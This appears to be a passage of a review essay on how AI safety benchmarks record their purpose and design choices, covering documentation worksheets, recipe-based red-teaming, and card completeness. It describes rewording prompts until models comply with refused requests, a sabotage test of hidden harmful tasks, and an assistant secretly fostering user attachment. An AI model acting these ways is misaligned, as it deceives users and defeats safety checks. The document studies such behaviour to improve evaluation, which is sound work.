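The assembly module exposes the lack of disguised requests because it is meant to ensure that the chosen items provide enough evidence for every capability, and the makers promised to measure recognition of unnamed fraud. Their evidence shows that the raters disagreed, but not that 100 open requests are enough. It also shows that the makers could have kept the 11 disguised requests on which the raters agreed. The worksheet has no question about rejected alternatives, so this is known only because the makers were candid about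 their selection. Bean and colleagues recommend that makers also discuss their main design trade-offs, which would cover the choice between clear answers and harder requests.

Other parts of the record show further gaps in the test. When makers connect the capability to a bank's needs, they should notice that a bank also wants its chatbot to help honest customers, which the test doesn't measure. The content module shows that every request is in English, which is a problem if the bank has customers who write in Spanish. The answers on adaptation show that the test uses single messages without the instructions a bank would give its chatbot, so it doesn't cover a scam that unfolds over several messages, even if its scores are stable.

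The justification for extraction is the weakest in the table. The judge's agreement with human labels is evidence that it can identify a refusal, but the makers need evidence that a refusal comes from recognising fraud and not just from reacting to giveaway words. The answers on accumulation have another problem, because the bank can't tell from a total of 95 whether all five failures involved fake invoices.

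### Value choices and real harms

ECBD is a general framework for benchmarks, and none of its 20 questions is specifically about whose values define a harm. Yu and colleagues include this question in their guidance for safety benchmarks, a set of ten recommendations broken down into a 37-item checklist.

Three recommendations concern coverage. Test makers should document blind spots, look for new risks, and treat known machine-learning failures, such as contamination, as safety problems. Another three concern risk. Makers should relate failure rates to how often the dangerous situation arises, justify any severity scale, and report uncertainty. The last four are to define constructs openly, record versions of everything, base test scenarios on real use, and revise the test with help from the people affected.

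Under the recommendation on constructs, makers state whether their judgements of harm come from experts, policies or affected communities, and which of those judgements people contest. For the fraud test, the makers would have to decide whether a request for a misleading but legal sales letter counts as fraud. They would also have to look again at the raters' disagreements. Yu and colleagues argue that makers should treat systematic disagreement about harm between demographic groups as information rather than noise. If older raters had recognised scams in the disguised requests that younger raters missed, the makers would have learned something about who is at risk.

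Yu and colleagues applied their recommendations to their own small benchmark on American teenagers' mental-health conversations. To combine cases of different severity, they worked with experts to convert four clinical levels of need into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. These weights are value judgements, but a reader who thinks the third level deserves more than 0.4 can change it and recalculate.

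They also want makers to explain how a proxy, such as a refusal rate, relates to real harm. Their simplest method is to multiply the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are among real users. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81 percent of requests for sexual content and 85 percent of those involving violence or extremism on AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Sexual requests made up about 5.9 percent of queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, against 0.8 percent for violence and extremism. The estimated rate of harmful responses was therefore about 1.2 percent of all queries for sexual content and 0.12 percent for violence and extremism, a tenfold difference that the refusal rates conceal. (The paper's main text transposes some of these figures, which are consistent in its appendix.)

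The same arithmetic shows how much the fraud test leaves out. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 requests for help with fraud, 100 of them open and 900 disguised. A model that refuses 95 percent of open requests would help with five of them. If it also missed half of the disguised requests, it would help with another 450, and the test could not detect those failures because it contains no disguised requests.

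Yu and colleagues judged that AIR 2024 fully addressed seven of the checklist's items, partly addressed 15 and did not address the other 15. It did well on stating whose values informed its judgements, because its makers drew its categories from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies. But the makers reported refusal rates without confidence intervals and had no check for contamination.

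The checklist is better than ECBD at prompting makers to think about values and deployment, but it requires them to justify only some choices. The two would work well together, with the checklist's questions about values added to ECBD's capability module and its questions about real-world use added to the content and evidence modules.

### When a justification isn't enough

Makers can write a justification after making the choice, just as they can reword a test's purpose to fit the finished items. Some revision is normal. Zieky describes test development as moving back and forth between stages, and developers have to revise a claim if they can't get the evidence for it within their constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest using the worksheet while building a benchmark, but makers don't have to date their answers.

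Requiring makers to support each choice helps somewhat, because readers can check any evidence the makers wrote down. However, the worksheet's questions are about evidence that supports each choice, so makers can easily leave out evidence that doesn't. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends a stricter procedure. Researchers state the inference they want to draw and the conditions that would make it valid, give evidence for and against those conditions, and then limit the inference to what the evidence supports. Under this procedure, the fraud test's makers would have to cite the bank's records against their own test, because most real scam attempts in those records look nothing like the test's 100 requests. They would then have to withdraw the claim about unnamed fraud.

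This documentation also takes considerable time and effort. Zieky recalls that when Educational Testing Service introduced evidence-centered design, developers complained about having to "waste time" documenting things everybody knew, and outside experts considered the process "overkill". The extra work began well before the benefits appeared, and developers took several years to become comfortable with the method. Some critics dismissed it as "a bunch of new words for things we are already doing". Mislevy and his colleague Geneva Haertel agreed that the words were new but replied that they helped testers understand their existing work more deeply.

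Liu and colleagues believe the benefits of ECBD outweigh its drawbacks, but they acknowledge that the documentation and experiments could be expensive and might discourage people from building benchmarks. They also worry that makers will treat it as a checklist. In the worksheet's instructions, they write that it isn't one and that makers needn't answer every question perfectly. Yu and colleagues call theirs a checklist and mark each item as low, medium or high effort. For example, they rate stating whose values inform the judgements as low effort and involving affected communities as high effort. They warn that such demands could widen inequalities between well-funded and poorer research groups.

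Zieky's experience suggests that evidence-centered design adds most when developers are measuring something new, as many safety tests do, and least when they are writing new versions of an established test. There is still no direct evidence that ECBD produces better benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues leave studies with benchmark makers to future work.

A well-argued choice can still be wrong. The fraud test's makers might reason that a model that refuses an open request must know what fraud is, so it will probably recognise a disguised request too. This is plausible, and they could test it by giving the model the 11 disguised requests on which the raters agreed. If it refused only three, that would seriously weaken their argument. Zieky states that developers who use evidence-centered design still need to collect validation evidence, including expert judgements of the tasks and comparisons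 between test scores and outside measures.

Outsiders can do some of this checking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks to 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Tests of the same construct should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). If the fraud test ranked models almost exactly as a general knowledge test did, its makers would have to explain why they thought it measured resistance to fraud. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that outsiders also need results for individual items to work out what drives a score. They could then see whether the five requests the model failed on were the five that didn't contain an obvious word like "phishing".

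## How does building a test set from a recipe record what its makers wanted to test?

A recipe for a test set is a reusable procedure that lists the dimensions a test should cover, such as kinds of harm and countries, and generates prompts from combinations of them. Makers can fill in a card or worksheet after finishing the items, but they have to write a recipe beforehand because the language model that generates the prompts needs to be told what to vary. A recipe should therefore be good evidence of what a test's makers meant to cover if they chose its contents themselves, but in Google's published demonstration of the method, a language model chose most of the contents.

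### The steps in AART

Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, proposed building safety tests from recipes. The name stands for AI-assisted red-teaming, and red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. They argue that people who do this by hand often leave their requirements vague, so nobody can reliably tell afterwards how well they did. AART has four steps:

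- Problem definition: an application's developers agree with colleagues on the test's dimensions, such as kinds of harm, regions, or the ways attackers phrase requests. They then ask a language model for terms under each dimension. For a hate-speech policy, they might ask for common topics of hate speech and get back a list that includes racism and homophobia.
- Problem scoping: the developers cut the terms that don't matter to them and decide how many prompts each remaining term should get.
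- Query generation: a program passes combinations of terms to a language model, which writes prompts to match.
- Review: each prompt carries labels for the terms behind it. By counting the labels, the developers can see how well the set covers each dimension without paying anyone to annotate it.

In the demonstration, the model also had to explain why each prompt was harmful and why it suited its region. These explanations resemble the justifications in ECBD's worksheet, but they are weak evidence that the prompts test what they should, because the same model wrote both. Radharapu and colleagues list some prompts that may be harmless, including one from a scholar documenting hate crimes against an Ethiopian community.

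AART records the range of situations a test should include and their proportions. It has no step for defining the construct, choosing a scoring rule, or explaining why these dimensions matter more than others.

### What the demonstration produced

Radharapu and colleagues imagined an application that writes English text for users worldwide. Its developers worry most about people seeking information about dangerous or illegal activities. The recipe had three dimensions: harm concepts (such as credit card fraud), text formats (such as press releases) and regions. It produced 3,269 prompts.

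To measure coverage, they searched the prompts for the terms on the recipe's three lists. They did the same for samples from four public datasets and for a set they generated by adapting an automated method from Ethan Perez and colleagues. The table gives the number of matches divided by the number of prompts.

| Test set | Prompts | Harm concepts | Formats | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 4,291 | 0.102 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
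| ParlAI Dialogue Safety | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 2,361 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | 38,961 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Adaptation of Perez and colleagues | 3,899 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| AART | 3,269 | 0.384 | 0.148 | 0.410 |

This comparison was bound to favour AART because the keywords came from its own recipe. The instructions for the adapted method specified dangerous content but didn't mention regions, so its score of 0.000 for regions is unsurprising. The figures show that the model largely followed the recipe. They also support Radharapu and colleagues' point that developers who reuse an old test set for a new application may underestimate its risks. They are not evidence that AART's prompts expose more failures, because the comparison doesn't include any models' responses.

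Keyword matching also misses a lot. A prompt that asks for a "poem" doesn't match the listed term "poems", and a prompt written for Southern Europe might mention only Rome. Radharapu and colleagues therefore read 120 prompts, choosing for each dimension 20 that contained a keyword and 20 that didn't. They judged 92.5 percent to be of good quality and useful for adversarial testing. The intended harm appeared in 99.2 percent and the intended region in 96.7 percent, but only 85.0 percent used one of the requested formats in a plausible way. In many of the other 18, the model had written a plain request for advice instead of asking for, say, a press release. Because they didn't pick the prompts purely at random, these percentages are only a rough guide to the other 3,149.

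### How much of the grid the recipe could reach

A recipe lets outsiders work out what a test could not have covered. The paper's appendix lists 70 harm concepts, 74 formats and 26 regions, so each harm has 74 × 26 = 1,924 possible pairs of format and region.

The program ran twice for each harm. Each run drew three formats and three regions at random, giving nine pairs, so two runs could cover at most 18 of the 1,924 possible pairs, or about 0.9 percent. Across all 70 harms, the maximum is 1,260 of 134,680 combinations of harm, format and region. Even if each of the 3,269 prompts had used a different combination, the set would have covered only 2.4 percent of the total.

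Low coverage of the full grid isn't necessarily a problem. Few developers need to test combinations such as a cookie policy about cockfighting in Micronesia, and Radharapu and colleagues wanted to leave the model some freedom to pick formats and regions that suited each harm. But low coverage matters to anyone who cares about a particular region. For each harm, the program draws three of 26 regions on each of two runs, so a given region has about a 22 percent chance of coming up. A company launching in Eastern Europe could expect the program to have paired that region with about 15 of the 70 harms, chosen at random.

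The finished prompts were also less balanced than the random draws. Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia account for 53.4 percent of all region mentions, but any five of the 26 regions would account for about 19 percent if mentions were spread evenly. Some of the imbalance may come from the counting method, since "Asia" also matches "Western Asia" and a prompt that names only a city isn't counted. The harms are also unevenly spread, with five of the 70 accounting for 31.6 percent of the matches.

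For formats, Radharapu and colleagues could use the labels on the prompts, which don't have this problem. About 5 percent of the prompts were how-tos, while 13 other formats appeared in only one prompt each. A recipe therefore shows what the makers asked for, but readers need the labels to see roughly what was produced. Some prompts didn't follow their assigned format, which suggests that the labels can be wrong too.

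### Whose choices the lists record

Radharapu and colleagues left the model's lists unrevised to show the wide range of prompts the method could generate. The list of harms includes circuses, landfills, horse racing and smoking, none of which is normally a crime. It has separate entries for "kidnapping" and "kidnappings". The list of formats includes a stray sentence in which the model introduces more examples, and the program treated that sentence as another format.

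Every entry on the list of harms got two runs, so these oddities affected the balance of the test. Kidnapping got four runs and murder got two. The seven entries that begin with "drug" got 14 of the 140 runs. Nobody on the team had decided that drugs were its biggest concern, though readers might reasonably conclude that if a developer had written the list.

The lists are therefore better evidence of the model's habits than of anyone's intentions. Radharapu and colleagues stress that human review of the lists is critical in real use, and a reviewed recipe is much better evidence of what its makers intended. If the makers published the lists from before and after review, readers could see every term they cut. This would take almost no extra work and would supply the record of rejected alternatives that the documentation forms lack. The makers would still need to add their reasons, because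 they could have cut a term for being irrelevant, too sensitive, or too hard to score.

Recording where each surviving term in a recipe came from would also help, because it would show which ones a person had proposed. *CART* (2026), a later red-teaming method, similarly labels each prompt by whether it repeats, adapts or expands a stored case or was generated without one.

### The fraud test as a recipe

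Suppose the makers of the fraud test had started with a recipe for all 130 requests, including the 30 disguised ones they later dropped.

| Dimension | Term | Planned | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The request names the fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Openness | The request doesn't name the fraud | 30 | 0 |
| Kind of fraud | Five kinds, including phishing and fake invoices | 26 each | 20 each |
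| Language | English | 130 | 100 |

The zero in the second row is hard to miss. It is in the same file that generated the prompts, so the makers would have to edit the plan to hide it, whereas they could leave it out of an Eval Factsheet. The last row shows just as clearly that the test has nothing in Spanish.

A recipe helps much less with dimensions nobody thought of. The table has no row for conversation length, so it wouldn't remind a reader that real scams often unfold over several messages. It also doesn't explain why 30 disguised requests would have been enough, or what the bank should conclude from a score of 95. The makers would still need something like ECBD's worksheet for that, whose questions they could attach to each row.

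### Specifications for each kind of harm

Most terms on AART's lists are one or two words long, too short to settle borderline cases such as the misleading but legal sales letter. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English from Tencent and Beijing Normal University. DiagSafe sorts harms under 84 labels, including fraud. Each label's specification gives a definition, the principles behind it, the behaviours that count as dangerous, and the behaviours that are allowed. The makers of a fraud test would deal with the sales letter under allowed behaviours.

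DiagSafe's specifications began as 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. A language-model agent merged these and expanded them into draft labels. Safety experts then checked the sources, corrected the rules, clarified the boundaries and removed labels unrelated to safety. AART's demonstration skipped this expert review, so DiagSafe's specifications are much better evidence of what people wanted to test.

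One language model then writes prompts from each specification, varying the language, the number of turns and the style of attack. Another uses the specification to write a rubric for each prompt, listing the harms to look for and the exceptions to allow. Readers can trace an item from a public rule to a specification, then to a prompt and its scoring criteria, so if the item looks wrong, they can find where the mistake was made. Experts compared 336 of the prompts with their specifications and found that 324 were harmful, or potentially harmful, in the way the label described.

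The specifications were too general for automatic scoring. Three experts used them to label 236 responses as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on nearly 98 percent. Li, Huang and colleagues then had a judge model, Hy3, label the same responses. It matched the experts' majority verdict on 206 with a generic instruction and 205 with the specification, but on 225 with each prompt's own rubric. Two other judge models also did best with the rubrics. A definition of fraud that is clear enough for an expert may therefore still be too general for a judge model, and makers who want a complete record of their scoring rules should publish the rubrics as well.

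Li, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's drafts limit what the specifications cover, and that the benchmark may miss rare, new or very local harms. Expert review is probably less helpful for finding these gaps than for fixing errors, since correcting a bad definition is easier than noticing a missing label.

### Tests that change on every run

Some recent tools generate new items for each run. This makes the test harder for models to memorise, but it leaves no fixed set of prompts to publish, so the recipe is the main thing two runs have in common.

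*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool from Anthropic. Researchers give it a seed, a configuration file containing a description of a behaviour, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. Models then interpret the description, invent scenarios, act them out with the model under test and score the results. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to cite every result with its seed.

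A good description can prevent readers from misinterpreting a score. In their description of Bloom's sabotage test, Gupta and colleagues specify that they are interested in whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task when instructed, not whether it is motivated to do so on its own. Someone reading only the transcripts could easily confuse the two. But elsewhere in the report, they describe the same test as measuring "ability and willingness". That seems more accurate, because a model that refuses the task would get a low score even if it could carry it out.

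The description alone doesn't determine what Bloom tests, so the seed also has to name the models. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions from the same definition of political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Anthropic sensibly expects researchers to keep adjusting the description and settings until sample scenarios capture what they intend. But the final seed contains only the version that worked, so readers won't know what the researchers rejected unless the researchers also publish the earlier versions.

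Seeds also vary in how much they explain. Meridian Labs' *Behaviors*, a guide to a later version of the tool, recommends that users define a behaviour concretely, state its boundaries, and describe what an evaluator would see in a transcript. Users can also put instructions for the judge in the same file. But the built-in description for emotional bonding is two sentences long. It describes an assistant that secretly wants users to become attached to it and steers conversations toward that goal, but doesn't explain how to distinguish this from ordinary kindness to a lonely person.

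*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) fixes more of the process in advance. Its tests cover safety, factual errors, needless refusals and privacy. For each area, a specification sets the outside source that items must draw on, the checks that keep them within scope, and the rule for choosing the final set. The safety prompts, for example, draw on a public database of AI incidents, so each is based on a documented harm that doesn't depend on the opinions of the models under test.

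The selection rule shows the test's purpose particularly clearly. It scores each item by a weighted sum of difficulty, separability, novelty and diversity, with the largest weight on separability. If a fraction p of models respond acceptably to a prompt, its separability is p(1 − p). A prompt that half the models handle safely scores 0.25, one that 90 percent handle safely scores 0.09, and one that they all handle safely scores zero, however serious the harm. Deniz and colleagues evidently wanted a test that ranks models. A bank shouldn't treat a score on this test as an estimate of how often a chatbot would help real fraudsters, because the rule favours prompts that some models handle safely and others don't, rather than prompts that users often send.

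Having a separate specification for each construct also helped Deniz and colleagues explain a strange result. Their safety ranking was almost unrelated to one from aiXamine, an older set of fixed tests that Deniz and others had developed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.016. Of aiXamine's nine safety tests, seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. Tau rose to 0.670 when they used only the seven refusal tests, because the two kinds of test had pulled the average in opposite directions.

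They argue that HELM Safety has the same problem, but their evidence for this is less convincing. Across ten models, HELM's overall average had a tau of 0.600 with their ranking, compared with 0.511 for its refusal tests alone. Combining constructs makes any average harder to interpret, but it didn't weaken the agreement here.

### Recipes taken from existing tests

Makers can also derive a recipe from an existing benchmark. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Its software summarises a benchmark's topics, key terms and language requirements in a "domain card". Language models then write new questions to fill quotas for topic, format, difficulty and intent, which can be standard or adversarial. After each batch, the software counts what is missing and has the models write more.

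Every question keeps its labels, so readers can compare the mix of questions with the quotas. The two can differ, because the models produced different mixes of formats from the same quotas. Depending on the model, 3.5 to 14.1 percent of questions also failed later quality checks. If one topic or format loses more questions than the others, a test that met its quotas at first may no longer meet them when published.

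However, a domain card is a poor guide to what the original makers intended to test. It summarises what they put in the test, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it repeats any biases and gaps. A card based on the fraud test's 100 published requests would include phishing and fake invoices but probably nothing about disguised fraud. Someone could use it to generate thousands of new prompts that meet every quota and still leave out disguised fraud.

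### Tests derived from a developer's claims

The goals for a test can also come from claims a developer has already made about a model. Large AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's expected behaviour and the results of its safety tests. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, treat the claims in these documents as specifications and look for prompts that would test each one.

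Moshood and colleagues found 56 safety claims in the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, covering self-harm, violence and bias. Outsiders could test 29 of them by sending prompts to the models. Most of the others concerned the models' internal workings or tests that outsiders can't repeat. The team then selected 97 prompts on the same three subjects from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. Three researchers checked the possible pairings of prompts and claims, and found at least one relevant prompt for only 17 of the 29 claims.

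A test can therefore have a "self-harm" category without testing what a developer has claimed about self-harm. The figure of 17 isn't a fair measure of SORRY-Bench's quality, because its makers never set out to check these system cards. Moshood and colleagues also kept only prompts that a model ought to refuse, which ruled out tests of many other claims. But the exercise gives readers a list of the 12 claims that still need a test, which they couldn't get from the category names.

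Starting from a claim also helps testers choose the right scoring rule. One claim is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. A harmful response would be consistent with that claim, so counting refusals would be the wrong way to test it. The researchers decided that a switch from refusal to compliance would be evidence against only 11 of the 29 claims, and they had relevant prompts for nine of these. When they reworded the prompts, they confirmed 19 cases in which a model helped with a request it had refused. Because they had recorded which claims each prompt tested, they could trace these failures to six of the nine claims.

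Linking prompts to claims takes judgement, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on when refusal was the right measure. One disputable link involves a statement about Claude's results on BBQ, a test of social bias. According to the system card, Claude declines to answer some questions it has enough information to answer, but this doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues linked this claim to a request for racial slurs. When Claude answered a reworded version with a list of slurs, they counted the response as a counterexample.

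The list of slurs is a safety failure, but Anthropic was describing how Claude answers BBQ's questions and probably didn't mean the sentence to cover requests for slurs. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge the BBQ context but argue that the final clause makes a broader claim. They have published their annotations, so anyone who disagrees can remove that link and recount the results.

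## How much of a benchmark's purpose is actually written down?

Most papers that introduce a language-model benchmark define what it measures, but only about a third of safety benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Structured records are much less complete. On the Evaluation Cards platform, the typical benchmark has the equivalent of three of 28 fields filled in, mainly because nobody has made a card for it.

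### What the makers' papers contain

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, using the makers' papers, websites and code. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. Scores averaged 10.7 for design and 10.1 for documentation, so the typical benchmark only partly met these criteria.

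The design criteria include whether makers define the ability they are testing, explain how they turned it into tasks, and describe how people should and shouldn't interpret the scores. But they also include things like reporting how well humans do, so 10.7 is only a rough guide to how clearly makers stated their purpose. Version 0.5 of the AI Safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons got the highest design score, and MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, got the lowest. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues didn't assess construct validity, which they thought would need experts in each subject.

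Two later reviews covered many more benchmarks. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445, and answered a set of questions about each. The review by Yu and colleagues is smaller, but all 210 of its benchmarks concern safety.

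| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | Bean and colleagues |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | Bean and colleagues |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% | Bean and colleagues |
| Acknowledged uncertainty | 94% | Yu and colleagues |
| Based definitions or measures on an outside framework, regulation or standard | 38% | Yu and colleagues |
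| Stated which risks the benchmark doesn't cover | 34% | Yu and colleagues |

The experts judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term being defined has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1 percent of the sample, often had contested definitions.

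A contested definition can still be useful. If the makers of a harmlessness test write that a response counts as harmful only if it would help someone break the law, readers who prefer a broader definition at least know what the score leaves out. Where there is no consensus on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest also stating what the construct is not. For example, the fraud test's makers could state that the misleading but legal sales letter does not count as fraud.

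The 53.4 percent for validity evidence is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, which matters for safety because companies build many of the tests they use.

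The makers of only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 percent) specified what their tests didn't cover, and this is the most important figure for safety benchmarks. Readers of the other 138 have to guess why something is missing. Almost all the makers acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a general disclaimer that no test is perfect, which doesn't help anyone find a gap.

Yu and colleagues also counted how often makers gave a good reason for the scale they used to grade the severity of harm. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of severity, 14 justified the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The others relied on the makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. This result covers a single choice in a small group of benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues describe all their counts as indicative trends. But it fits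 what Liu and colleagues found in the papers for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, whose makers described their choices more often than they justified them.

### Why the typical card is almost empty

Reuel and colleagues looked at structured records instead of papers. In June 2026, the Evaluation Cards platform held 101,955 reported results on 635 benchmarks. Its software gives each benchmark a completeness score, which is the average of 28 equally weighted fields. A field scores 1 if it has an entry and 0 if it is empty, and a field with several parts scores the fraction filled in. Recording whether a score is a percentage or a yes/no result therefore counts as much as recording the test's goal.

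The median was 10.7 percent, or 3 out of 28. The fields for the score and its type were filled in for every benchmark, but the fields that would help a reader interpret the score were mostly blank.

However, this median mostly reflects how many benchmarks have cards. Only 211 of the 635 had one of the automatically generated BenchmarkCards that the platform imports. The rest had little to score apart from the results. In the platform's record for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had results on 118 benchmarks, the 64 with cards scored 93 percent for completeness and the other 54 scored 11 percent.

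Almost no benchmarks fell in between, because the software fills nearly every field it can when it generates a card. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had entries in 26 of the 28 fields. The other two, the link to a preregistration and the note on whether the benchmark is still in use, were empty for every benchmark in the corpus. If the software had produced cards for another 107 benchmarks, most benchmarks would have had one, and the median number of filled fields would have risen sharply even if test makers had written nothing more.

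The 10.7 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how much makers have written about their tests. A benchmark with a careful 40-page paper would score about 11 percent if nobody had run the software on it. The figure better reflects how little a reader can look up in a standard format, which is still a problem for a bank comparing five safety tests.

The 0.0 percent for preregistration means that nobody had added a link to a registered plan, but some makers may have registered one elsewhere. The two databases that supply the platform's test descriptions and results have no field for preregistration, so someone would have to add each link separately.

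The number of benchmarks is also in some doubt. According to the paper's appendix, the team started with 555 entries, merged duplicates, and ended with 635, although merging should have lowered the count. EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, a guide from the group that built the platform, gives 632 for the same month. How the platform divides test suites can also affect the median. A later version of the platform's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, lists 311 benchmarks under aiXamine alone. If a suite that large has no cards, it can pull the median down by itself.

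The *Quickstart* advises readers to treat every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That is reasonable when a company publishes a score without the settings it used, but it is unfair to the makers of a benchmark that has no card, since the blank fields may only mean that the software hasn't processed their paper yet.

### What a filled field is worth

Completeness is also a poor guide to quality, because the scoring software only checks whether a field has an entry. For example, the unhelpful entry on out-of-scope uses in BBQ's sample BenchmarkCard would get full credit. The fraud test's makers could give the goal as "to test whether models refuse to help with fraud" and get the same score as if they had explained whether they meant open fraud, disguised fraud or both.

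Even people who write checklists can leave out the reasons for their answers. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues applied the BetterBench criteria to BetterBench in the version of the paper they submitted for peer review. They answered yes to the item on whether the makers had documented their assumptions about values, but left the space for a justification blank.

Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence that a safety evaluation was rigorous. To discourage this, the platform gives no grades and has no pass mark, though they admit they can't fully prevent scores from being misread this way. They also point out that a benchmark can score well while leaving out information that exists only in its makers' internal records. The discarded requests in the fraud test are information of this kind.

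### Cards written by language models

The cards on the platform come from a system that Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) at IBM describe in *Auto-BenchmarkCard*. They built it because completing a card by hand takes so much time and labour that few people do it. The system works in three phases:

- Extraction: the user names a benchmark, and the software looks it up in Unitxt, a library of evaluation datasets and settings. It follows the links there to collect the description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and converts the benchmark's paper into plain text.
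- Composition: a language model uses this material to fill in the card, including the goal, the method and the limitations. A separate tool then adds possible risks from IBM's catalogue.
- Validation: a language model breaks the card into short statements that can each be checked. The software searches the collected material for relevant passages, and a program called FactReasoner compares each statement with them.

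FactReasoner gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. The score is near 1 if the passages support the statement, near 0 if they contradict it, and about 0.5 if they do neither. When a statement scores low, either a language model rewrites that field using only the relevant passages or a person corrects it. Hofmann and colleagues describe the system but do not measure how accurate its finished cards are.

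This should work well for aims that the makers stated somewhere. Suppose the fraud test's paper includes a sentence on page 9 saying that the makers wanted to help banks choose a chatbot. The software could find it and put it in the goal field, where a reader comparing several tests would see it at once. The card format also has a place to record the source and evidence for each field, so a sceptical reader could check page 9.

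A card assembled from existing records can't recover reasons that the makers never wrote down. If the paper doesn't mention the 30 disguised requests, the card won't either, and every statement on it could still score close to 1. A language model might supply an invented reason, such as that the makers used plain requests because raters agree about them more easily. FactReasoner would find no passage about this and should score it at about 0.5, so it would probably be flagged. It should be, because a plausible invented reason is worse than a blank. But the person asked to correct the field would need to have worked on the test or know someone who had.

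Omissions can also make an accurate card misleading. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check, because the sources support it. They suggest a separate test of comprehensiveness, which could detect when a card omits something in the paper, but not when the paper omits something the benchmark's makers knew.

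Another problem is that the software checks the card against the makers' description of the test, not the test itself. If the makers wrongly claim in their paper that the fraud test measures recognition of disguised fraud, a card repeating that claim would score close to 1, even though all 100 requests name the fraud openly. The risks on the card, by contrast, come from the software's own matching against IBM's catalogue, so a reader shouldn't assume that the makers set out to test for them.

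### Why makers write down so little

The most common explanation for gaps in documentation is the effort it takes to write. Hofmann and colleagues cite evidence from model cards, the equivalent documents for AI models, in which developers often describe the model and its training but leave the fields for evaluation, limitations and risks blank. One study they cite found that only 14 percent of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96 percent of those entries were identical. Requiring an entry may therefore produce copied text if the question is hard to answer.

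Reuel and colleagues add that new forms often duplicate work. A company that has already described its evaluations in a system card is reluctant to enter the same facts in another format, and the six forms compared earlier overlap a good deal. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues blame lack of knowledge, assuming that makers build poor benchmarks unintentionally because they don't know what a good one needs. They also note that many improvements are quick, such as adding a contact person, so the effort required can't explain everything.

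Makers also get little reward for careful documentation. In the BetterBench assessment, MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, scored 11.0. The companies behind GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. A test maker could reasonably conclude that better documentation wouldn't make anyone more likely to use the test. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept only benchmarks that meet some or all of the BetterBench criteria. That would create an incentive, but they acknowledge that makers could collect points on the easy criteria, which don't include stating a reason for each choice.

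Design reasons are probably lost mainly because documentation comes late. BetterBench divides a benchmark's life into five stages and places documentation, which includes explaining design decisions, third, after design and implementation. By then, six months might have passed since the fraud test's makers dropped the disguised requests, and the person who argued for keeping them might have left. Bean and colleagues recommend using their checklist early in the design phase and publishing it as an appendix, with an explanation for every item the makers skipped. Software like Auto-BenchmarkCard removes much of the effort and duplication, but it can't make documentation start earlier because it relies on what the makers have already published.

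## What have audits found when they compared a safety test's purpose with its content?

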